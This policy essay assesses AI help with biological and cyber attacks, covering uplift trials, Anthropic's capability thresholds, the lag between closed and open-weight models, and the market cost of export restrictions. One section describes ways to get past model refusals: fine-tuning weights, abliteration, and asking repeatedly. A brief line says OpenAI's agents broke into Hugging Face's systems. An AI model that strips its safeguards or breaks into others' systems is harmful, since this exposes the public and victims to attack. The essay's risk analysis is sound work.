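In red-teaming, experts play the attacker and try to get dangerous help from a model. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarizes *New York Times* interviews with several of these experts. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, described a chatbot that "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". The developer added safeguards after his test, but he considered them insufficient. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm.

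A transcript can reveal a specific flaw in the safeguards, often within hours, that the developer can then fix. But it can't settle that dispute, because a red-teaming exercise usually has no comparison group to show how far the same person would have got with a search engine. Relman also knows far more microbiology than the attacker he was playing, so he can tell a workable suggestion from nonsense. The experts in the same report said that carrying out an attack would still take considerable expertise beyond a chatbot's instructions.

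### The trial in a real laboratory

To measure uplift directly, researchers have to compare people who have a model with similar people who don't. Early trials were small and involved no lab work. In 2025 Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with basic internet resources and others with a version of Claude whose safeguards it had removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists no such trial for any of the six other developers in its comparison.

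*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the first randomised trial in a wet laboratory, where people handle living material. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial with 153 people who had almost no hands-on laboratory experience, although half of them came from biological fields. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked through tasks that together resemble producing a virus, using a virus that does not cause disease.

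The organisers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and the other 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. They gave both groups goals but no instructions, and the staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), so the uplift was minus 1.4 percentage points. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that, with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

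The team had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8 per cent without a model and 40.4 per cent with one. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it would probably have missed a moderate benefit from using a model.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI access lowered the chance of success. They put the probability of some benefit at about 86 per cent.

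For the three core tasks together, the estimated success rate with models was 1.32 times the rate without them, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If that is right, a group in which 6.6 per cent succeed without models would reach 8.7 per cent with them. At the upper end of the interval, it would reach 15.5 per cent.

The partial results also favour the models. On 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of the assisted participants succeeded than of the others, and 68.8 per cent of the assisted group kept cells alive and growing to the required standard, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the assisted group's confidence in the models fell over the weeks.

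### What the trial implies for 2026 models

Most participants relied on models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only in August, on the 28th day of the trial. The 5.2 and 6.6 per cent therefore don't show that today's models are harmless. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

The reason for the failures also matters, because better models could help a lot if novices failed because the models misled them, but only a little if they failed for lack of practical skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a SecureBio and RAND study by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so lack of practical skill was not the only barrier. In one comparison, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong materials and method,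 while a 2026 model recommended the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, had already told journalists that the models often produced plausible but wrong answers.

This makes it more likely that uplift has increased since 2025, but it is evidence only about the quality of the models' advice. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models, so any estimate of how many more novices would succeed with the better advice is a guess.

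The trial may also have overstated what a novice could do alone. The researchers gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, simplified some tasks, and never asked anyone to combine the pieces into a complete project. Doing well in the trial therefore does not show that someone could mount an attack.

### Whether practical skill is the real barrier

Sceptics have long said that getting information is the easy part of making a biological weapon. In early 2024 Hyperdimensional's *AI Biorisk* argued that a weapon also needs equipment, experiments and know-how that no chatbot can provide, and that governments should control the physical steps. It cited a RAND exercise in which teams with a model wrote plans no more viable than those of teams with only the internet. The models tested are now more than two years old, but the argument about equipment does not depend on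 that result.

Olvera calculates in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that a project with seven steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of working, would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. A model that helps with planning improves only a few of those steps, so the overall odds stay very low.

The arithmetic is right, but the overall chance of success depends on how many steps the AI helps with. Raising the chance of success at one of the seven steps from 50 to 90 per cent lifts the overall chance from 0.8 to 1.4 per cent. Raising all seven from 50 to only 60 per cent lifts it to 2.8 per cent, about three and a half times the original figure. A person who fails can also often try again, as participants in the 2025 trial could. Olvera is surely correct that any one novice would probably fail, but a government also has to consider how many might try.

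Jia, Bostock and Mak dispute the claim about practical skill in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. Drawing on the SecureBio team's roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, and that relying on people's inexperience is a poor security strategy. SecureBio builds tests that AI developers use, so it has a professional stake in the subject. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* takes a middle position, arguing that the need for laboratories, equipment and trained staff still holds attackers back, but less than it used to.

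In the 2025 trial, more than half of the novices without models learned to maintain living cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. This result supports Jia and colleagues. But about 94 per cent of all participants still failed to complete the core sequence, which supports Olvera.

If the sceptics are right, denying a novice the newest model achieves little, and officials would do better to watch laboratories and suppliers. The sceptics' case is weaker for a team that already includes experienced biologists, because it has the practical skill but may lack a rare specialist.

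### What Anthropic found in its own models

Anthropic has separate chemical and biological weapons thresholds for novices and for experienced teams. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain, and then use, a weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the second, CB-2, which covers novel weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

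Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, dated 9 June, treats the underlying model as having CB-1 capabilities, though the company said it could not be fully confident either way. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of CB-2 but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

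The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a crop-defence exercise. Anthropic paired each of six PhD biologists with an expert in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical plant disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and three were generalists. Two of the three pairs with a generalist outperformed all three pairs with a plant disease specialist. Independent graders estimated that the work would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI.

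The result is striking, but it comes from six pairs, and a different six biologists might have reversed the ranking. No pair worked without a model, so the time saved is the graders' estimate. The result does fit the accounts of several red-teamers, who told Anthropic that the model had done work they would normally have taken to a specialist consultant.

Other exercises showed the model's limits. Five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced model user, worked on plans for a catastrophic attack. None produced a plan without critical gaps. Reviewers found that the model rarely produced new ideas, was too optimistic, and sometimes identified flaws in a plan but proceeded with it anyway. Anthropic placed the model below CB-2 mainly because of its weak originality and poor strategic judgment. The company did not test any of the biological designs in a laboratory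 before launch.

All these exercises used either the final Mythos 5 or an earlier version of the model from which Anthropic had removed the safeguards. They indicate how much help somebody could get by stealing the weights or defeating every safeguard. An ordinary Fable 5 subscriber would get less, because filters pass requests on sensitive biology to an older model. The amount of help an attacker would have lost under a restriction on Fable 5 therefore depends mostly on how well the filters worked, which the exercises didn't measure.

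Anthropic also conceded that a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing the unprotected biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. Barring foreign subscribers would not prevent such a theft.

Anthropic has judged later models similarly. In July 2026 it placed Claude Opus 5 at CB-1 but not CB-2. In its system card of 1 September, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards for the public version, Fable 5.1.

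These are all self-assessments. Outside specialists, including Deloitte and SecureBio, contributed, but Anthropic ran most of the tests, defined the thresholds and decided whether its model had crossed them. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and found that the CB-2 decision depended mainly on exercises with human experts, possibly fewer than ten, of whom only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

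The definition has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's earlier wording concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new wording concerns replacing a world-leading specialist, a change the company describes as a clarification. The earlier wording would have made it harder to explain why a model that significantly helps well-resourced teams stays below the threshold.

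Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep its models below a threshold that would require more expensive protections, and some reason to advertise how powerful they are. Even so, it published a good deal of evidence against its own conclusion, and the card shows how close the decision was. A government that wanted to restrict a model on biological grounds would need better evidence than this, ideally from a larger trial run by someone other than the developer.

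### Whom a nationality rule covers

If such a trial found substantial uplift, the benefit of a restriction would depend on the share of would-be attackers it shut out. A rule against foreign persons looks broad, because about 96 per cent of the world's population lives outside the United States, but it would not shut out an attacker who is an American citizen or permanent resident.

Past attackers have often lived in the country they attacked. The religious commune members who contaminated restaurant food in Oregon in 1984 lived in the same county as their victims. The FBI attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army laboratory in Maryland, who died before any trial. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attempted biological attacks in the 1990s, operated mainly in Japan, and a rule like the June 2026 one would have covered most of its members. Three cases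 are far too few for a statistical estimate, but the two American ones show that biological terrorism against Americans can also come from inside the United States.

A rule that bars only foreigners from using a model leaves it available to domestic attackers. Withholding the model from everyone would close that gap. An attacker abroad can also evade the rule by lying about his nationality or borrowing an American's account.

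Meanwhile, the rule reliably blocks honest people. A vaccine researcher in Toronto would lose the model on the same day as an attacker there, and she would be less likely to evade the rule. She could turn to other tools. After Claude Opus 5.5 refused a legitimate question about a diagnostic technique, a British microbiologist and a colleague got answers from four leading open-weight models, according to bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026). That refusal came from a safety filter, so narrower measures also burden legitimate users.

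Nationality rules can even weaken the testing that reveals biological risk. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) points out that many of the best biosecurity experts are Canadian, British or European. The deemed-export rule already applies when an American shares certain unpublished information about dangerous pathogens with them. A licence can take a month or more, while developers often finish evaluations in weeks. A company can delay its launch, test with Americans only or risk breaking the law.

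The Commerce Department's rules do let companies share some of this information without a licence with nationals of the 43 countries in the Australia Group, an alliance against chemical and biological proliferation. The State Department's rules on military technology are stricter and have no such exemption for biological agents. OpenAI complained to the White House about these obstacles in October 2025 and asked for a general authorisation for safety tests.

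Bloomfield and colleagues also credit the controls with giving developers a reason to test carefully before release, since a developer may be liable if its public model gives controlled biological information to a foreigner. They would keep that incentive but create an exception to the controls for approved testers from low-risk countries.

The June order made no such exception, even for Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards. Britain has since opened an AI Biosecurity Lab, one aim of which is to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million to it. Another order on the same terms could require Anthropic to get a licence before the lab's British scientists tested its newest model.

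## How long foreign and open-weight models leave a restriction effective

A restriction on a model lowers misuse only while the people it shuts out have no comparable alternative. Suppose the Commerce Department bars foreigners from an American model on the day of its release, and four months later a Chinese developer publishes the weights of an equally capable one. An attacker abroad can then download the Chinese model, so the American rule no longer hinders him, even if it stays in force.

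The capability lag is the time between a capability appearing in the best American model and appearing in a model outside US control. It sets the protected period, which is how long the restriction really keeps the capability from the people it covers:

protected period = capability lag − time lost to theft or copying

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. A restriction that began at launch would have worked until about 9 October with a lag of four months, or until about 9 February 2027 with a lag of eight. If a thief had put the weights online on 9 August, it would have worked for two months in both cases. Lutnick withdrew the actual order after 18 days, so foreign developers hardly had time to catch up.

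The hypothetical rule that prevented 0.3 biological attacks out of 100 attempts would also prevent fewer if it worked only until foreign or open-weight models caught up. If the 100 attempts were spread evenly over a year, the rule would prevent 0.1 attacks with a four-month lag and 0.2 with an eight-month lag.

If a government restricted every new American model, foreign attackers would stay four or eight months behind indefinitely, but no single capability would stay out of their reach for longer than that. The delay also depends on the attacker's task. If an older model is already good enough for that task, restricting the new one doesn't delay the attacker. Anthropic claimed this was true of the software flaws in the Fable 5 case.

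### Current estimates of the lag

Most public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and two government bodies, CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain. All three find the most recent leading model that an open-weight or Chinese model can match, and count the months between the two.

The best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. For each day, Epoch AI found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available that day. The standard was lenient, because when Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random samples of the test results, the open-weight model had to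 beat the older one in only 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI uses all its test results to estimate each model's capability and each task's difficulty on a single scale, where a model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability. It then identifies which earlier American model had the same capability. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier.

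In June the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which is six months older. On cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, gives the British institute's own results for both Chinese models. On 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, GLM-5.2 did as well as the best models from four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats that result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. For most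 of 2025 it had measured a lag of six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed.

Open-weight models do not seem to have narrowed the gap much further since. According to Epoch AI's summary page *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was the best open-weight model at cyber tasks in mid-October 2026 and matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. In September, Epoch AI had measured a lag of about seven months on a very different skill, reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

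### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the lag depend most on the choice of tests. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but was eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and some were private, so no developer could have tuned a model to those. DeepSeek's own technical paper puts the lag at three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch AI's estimate of four months would give roughly CAISI's eight, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its figure may be too low for this reason.

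Estimates of the lag also depend on when it is measured, because it is shortest on the day a strong open-weight model comes out and grows until the next one. Epoch AI averages the lag over all the days between releases, whereas CAISI and AISI each measure it for a single model at its release.

A bigger difficulty for policy is that all these figures measure how long ago the leading American models were as good as the best open-weight model is today. An official considering whether to restrict today's leading model needs to know how long outsiders will take to match it, and the two periods are equal only if progress is steady. The programmer yaroslavvb (2026) illustrates this in *How far behind is open-source AI?* with a general index on which GLM-5.2 scored 51 points, the same as an OpenAI model from 3.4 months earlier. Fable 5 scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag is little help in predicting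 when an open-weight model will reach that score.

The leading American models advanced unevenly in 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and the institute warned that its lag estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint test by the two governments in July, gave an early indication. Moonshot's new model took complete control of the target program in none of 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. On the simulated network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best models. The measured lag therefore depends on whether a single success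 counts as catching up, and one success in ten attempts may be enough for a patient attacker with a cheap model.

If Epoch AI's October figure counts back from GLM-5.3's announcement in August, that model matched the best closed models of January or February, before the April jumps. Open-weight models would then have gone at least six months without matching those jumps, so the protected period for the cyber abilities that worried officials in June may have been longer than the four-month estimates suggest. Most of the figures still fall within an earlier general range of four to eight months, based on outside data in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

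### Whether the lag is the same in biology

None of these estimates measures help with a biological weapon, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from its cyber results about anything else.

The lag may be shorter in biology, because much of the relevant knowledge is in published papers that any developer can train on. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 correctly answered 91.4 per cent of a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and Mythos Preview 92.9 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error. On a test of writing software exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and Mythos Preview 57.2. But the science questions have become too easy to distinguish the leading models. On a long programming task that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored only about half as high as Mythos Preview. If helping a novice in a laboratory requires similarly sustained work, the lag in biology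 could be longer than the general one.

The most direct evidence is second-hand. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* relays a TechCrunch report that the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. The article gives no separate figure for biology. The best models are still improving at virology. An unreleased model that SecureBio tested scored higher on the Virology Capabilities Test than any other the group had examined.

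Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released as an open-weight model in April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's general index, above the 143 to 148 scored by the models that most participants used in the 2025 laboratory trial. The index is an imperfect guide to the quality of laboratory advice, but a restriction on American models can probably no longer take away whatever uplift the trial's models gave. The protected period now covers only the additional uplift from newer models.

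### Why safeguards on downloaded weights do not last

Most of a hosted model's safeguards run on the developer's computers, so they don't protect a downloaded copy. The copy is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can train it further until it complies. Engineers can also find and suppress the internal pattern that produces refusals, a method called abliteration.

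Users can often get past a model's refusals with little effort. AISI reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a cyber task but complied after being asked again a few times. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused when testers simply asked it to build an exploit.

SecureBio tested 52 models on 542 biology questions written by 15 specialists. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the strictest closed models refused nearly all the dangerous questions, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. The test measured whether models answered, and those answers may still be wrong.

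A developer cannot undo the release of an open-weight model. In June, Anthropic could repair Fable 5's filters for every user at once, but Z.ai cannot do the same for copies of GLM-5.2 that other people hold.

The largest open-weight models need expensive chips, but this stops few people because anyone can rent the chips. AISI calculated that one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Smaller models eventually do the same work on cheaper machines. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card took a year or less to match the best models of any size.

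How much a restriction hinders an attacker depends on how the American model with its safeguards compares with the foreign model without them. In SaferAI's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that the testers could not finish the cyber part, while GLM-5.2 refused nothing. Someone who can't get past Anthropic's filters may already get more help from the older, weaker model. Barring him from the American model takes away very little, and its protected period is close to zero. The lag between American and foreign models matters much more for people who can jailbreak the American model, and for versions such as Mythos 5 that have fewer safeguards.

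### Distillation and theft

Distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, can shorten the lag without anyone stealing weights. It spares the weaker model's developer some of the expensive work of finding good answers to train on. But the weaker model mainly gains the abilities that the developer's questions brought out in the stronger one, and it must be fairly capable to start with.

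Outsiders have difficulty proving that one model was distilled from another. Researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the suggestion remains unproven.

A restriction on foreign access would make distillation harder, because a foreign laboratory would have to use false American identities or resellers, or settle for older models still on sale. The published estimates of the lag come from a period when American developers sold access in most of the world, so they already include whatever help distillation gave. The lag might be longer than any of them under a strict and lasting restriction, but there seems to be no published estimate of how much longer. A limit on mass querying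 could achieve some of the same delay while letting ordinary customers keep their access.

A restriction stops working against a thief as soon as the weights are stolen. It could still work against everyone else, since a state that had stolen a frontier model would have good reason to keep it secret, but if copies leaked, it would stop working against anyone. Barring foreign subscribers may also make theft more tempting to a government that can no longer buy access.

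### The foreign-availability test

American export law has long had a procedure for items that buyers can get elsewhere. The procedure, in Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations, applies to items that BIS controls for national-security reasons. Foreign availability exists if an item of comparable quality from a non-American source is actually available to the country in question in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. An exporter can ask for an assessment and supply the evidence. Even if the assessment finds foreign availability, the president can keep the control on national-security grounds while the government negotiates with the foreign supplier.

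Congress included the same idea in the Export Control Reform Act. The section that Lutnick cited in his June letter requires officials who identify an emerging technology for control to consider how far other countries have developed it and whether the control would limit its spread. The Commerce Department does not appear to have published a foreign-availability assessment of Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

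Open-weight models easily meet two of the three conditions, because anyone with an internet connection can download one and copies cost almost nothing, so the outcome depends on the third, comparable quality. On cyber tasks, the Kimi K3 results suggest that Mythos 5 had no foreign equal in the summer of 2026. Fable 5 is a harder case because the regulations, written for machines and components, don't settle whether an official should compare the American and foreign models as built, or compare the American service with its safeguards to a foreign copy without them. A biological restriction would also lack a public measure of comparable quality.

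The abandoned Diffusion Rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight one. The exemption was a simpler version of this test because it required no application. But it relied on general ability, and a closed model could be worse than an open-weight one overall and still be better at virology.

### What a delay is worth

The case for delay is strongest in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws before attackers get an equivalent. This is why AISI describes the lag as preparation time. How much defenders can do in four to eight months depends on how fast they work. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, quoted in The Next Web, says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

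Security fixes can themselves help attackers, because software makers often publish the code for a fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Preparation time therefore helps a company more if it can deliver updates in hours rather than weeks.

Most biological defences take longer than that to develop. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators first authorised a fully tested vaccine about eleven months later. Neither a four-month nor an eight-month lag would have been long enough, even though scientists knew from the start which virus they were fighting, and before an attack they would not know which agent to prepare for. A government could do more in a few months by stocking protective equipment or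 tightening checks on people who order dangerous materials, because those measures would work against many agents.

A delay can also allow time to negotiate with the other suppliers, and there is some sign that they might listen. Z.ai judged GLM-5.3 capable enough at hacking to hold back its weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It used the time for safety evaluation with vetted security partners, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains, and planned to publish the weights afterward. Two weeks is a short delay, but the company chose it voluntarily. An agreement among the few laboratories that publish leading open-weight models could add months.

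Sceptics can reply that a few months change little. Someone who has wanted to commit mass murder for years can wait that long, so a restriction may only postpone his attack. He may lose interest in the meantime, or the police may catch him, but it would be rash to count on either. Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July.

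The sceptics are right about a government that restricts a model and does nothing else. The 0.1 or 0.2 attacks in the example are prevented only if attackers do not wait for an equivalent model, or if their chance of success has fallen by the time they have one. So an official who proposes a restriction should be able to say what work will be done during the delay and how many months it will take. Such a plan might be realistic for patching the most important software, but it would not be for developing a vaccine against an unknown pathogen.

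A restriction could stay effective for several years only if the harmful capability were limited to the newest models and other developers could not reproduce it with the chips and data available to them. The weights would have to stay secure against foreign intelligence services, and distillation would have to fail or be easy to detect. American companies would also have to keep the capability out of anything they publish, and OpenAI and Google have already released open-weight models.

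## How a restriction changes American market share, and how that is measured

A restriction may delay attackers by only a few months, but the developer's customers can stay away for years. The developer loses sales while the model is unavailable. Afterwards, some buyers may avoid the developer because they fear another cut-off, and others may have settled on a rival's model. Lower revenue may also leave the developer less money for research. On the other hand, a country that keeps its best model to itself may stay ahead for longer.

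### Sales lost during the restriction

Anthropic probably lost little in direct sales in June 2026. It withdrew only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Fortune (2026) reported, and kept selling its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's revenue gives a rough upper limit on the loss. Its revenue run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year, was $47 billion in May, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* (2026). At that rate, it would have taken in about $2.4 billion during the 19-day Fable 5 shutdown. The United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of its sales in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), so somewhat more than $800 million would have come from abroad. The real loss must have been far smaller, because Fable 5 had been on sale for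 only three days.

Customers who went back to an older model also kept paying Anthropic. The new models cost $50 for every million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) they generated, twice the price of Opus, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). A customer who returned to Opus and generated the same amount of text still paid half as much as before. Claude Code, Anthropic's fast-growing programming tool, ran on models that the order did not restrict.

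A longer restriction would have cost more each month, because the older models would have had to compete with newer and newer rivals.

### Customers who fear another cut-off

Suppose a company in Warsaw is choosing between a hosted American model and a Chinese one that it can download. After allowing for price, the American model is worth $1 million a year more to the company, but a sudden cut-off would cost it $5 million in lost business and emergency work. If p is the chance it sees of a cut-off in any given year, the company leaves when

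p × $5 million > $1 million

which means when p is above 20 per cent. At 10 per cent the expected loss is $500,000 a year, and the company stays.

The company acts on the chance it perceives, whatever officials intend. Before 12 June, few buyers can have thought much about a cut-off. Lutnick's withdrawal of the order presumably reassured them somewhat, but they now know that a cut-off can happen. A ministry or hospital that could not tolerate even one interruption would leave at a chance much lower than 20 per cent. A yearly chance of 10 per cent amounts to a 41 per cent chance of at least one cut-off in five years.

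The buyer can also protect itself by keeping a second model ready. If a cut-off would then cost it only $2 million, it stays with the American developer until the yearly chance of a cut-off exceeds 50 per cent, although some of its work may go to the backup. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that companies in the American AI Exports Program would have to make contingency plans of this kind.

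Cheaper rivals make buyers more sensitive to the risk. If the Chinese developer cut its price until the American model was worth only $250,000 a year more to the Warsaw company, the company would leave once the risk reached 5 per cent. The same order can therefore reduce American market share more when good alternatives are cheap.

Chinese models carry risks too. The National Law Review warns that a company subject to US export controls can break them by how it uses a Chinese model. If the Warsaw company expected such problems to cost it $250,000 a year on average, it would stay with the American model until the chance of a cut-off exceeded 25 per cent.

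Muhaj and Kennedy (2026), in *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market*, predicted this kind of loss in March, three months before the order. They argued that infrastructure buyers plan several years ahead and avoid suppliers whose access rules are unstable, so Washington should treat predictability as "strategic capital".

### Developers who build on other models

Muhaj and Kennedy also expect some losses to become permanent. Once a foreign model is widely used, programmers write tools for it and governments buy systems that depend on it, which makes changing back expensive.

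The best evidence for this concerns Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to the National Law Review, developers had downloaded Qwen models more than a billion times by July 2026, and about 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face used Qwen as their base. Singapore's national model, SEA-LION, switched to a Qwen base, and developers in the United Arab Emirates built K2 Think on Qwen. A team that has trained a model further on its own data would have to repeat much of that training, and all of its testing, to switch to another base.

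Developers who only send requests to a hosted model can switch much more easily, and they can also switch back. OpenRouter, a platform that gives them access to hundreds of models through a single programming interface, publishes how many tokens each model processes. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026) analyzed a year of this data and found that DeepSeek had dropped to seventh place in March 2026 and was first by June. Elon Musk's xAI led for three months in the autumn of 2025 and then fell out of the top five.

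Lock-in is therefore mostly a concern among people who build on published weights. Anthropic does not publish its weights, so a restriction on Fable 5 doesn't take these customers away from it. American influence over them depends more on how good American open-weight models are. According to the National Law Review, more than a third of the national AI projects that build on an open model use an American one.

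### Revenue for research

Ron Wright, co-founder of a coalition of AI businesses, argues in *America won't win the AI race by ceding markets* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that companies need global sales to finance research. He was writing about chips, but the argument also applies to models. Anthropic told investors that it plans to reinvest revenue in research, staff and computing power, according to *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (ANI, 2026).

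A few weeks of lost sales would hardly affect that plan, because Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. Losing foreign customers for good would be more serious. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. If a third of its sales still came from abroad, a permanent ban on foreign customers would have cost it nearly $6 billion in revenue that quarter.

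Anthropic's costs would not fall as much as its revenue. It has committed about $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing, and must pay for some of the capacity even if it uses less, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It could use the idle chips for research for a while, but fewer customers would be paying for them.

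### Keeping the best model at home

The commercial argument for a restriction is that the United States can gain more by reserving its best models for American companies than by selling them abroad. Only those companies could use the newest model for software, science and developing the next generation of AI, and foreign laboratories could not train their own models on its answers.

There is some evidence that the second benefit is worth having. *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (Mint, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. According to Mint, these customers probably include rival laboratories that train on Claude's answers. On revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months, that share is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some of those sales may do American AI more harm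 than good. But a ban on foreigners would stop only some of these customers, since others would use false identities.

A government might also withhold the newest model from foreign customers without giving up much of the market. Muhaj and Kennedy describe the frontier as a premium, low-volume segment, and think most foreign customers want something affordable that works in their own language. Wright favours a similar policy for chips, with American companies selling older ones and holding back the newest. The June order in effect did this with models, since foreigners could still buy the older Opus 4.8.

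Open-weight models lag American models by only about four to eight months. If American companies could sell abroad only models at least six months old, foreign buyers would often be able to choose between an American model and a free one of about the same quality. The policy would preserve the technical lead but leave American companies with little to offer customers abroad.

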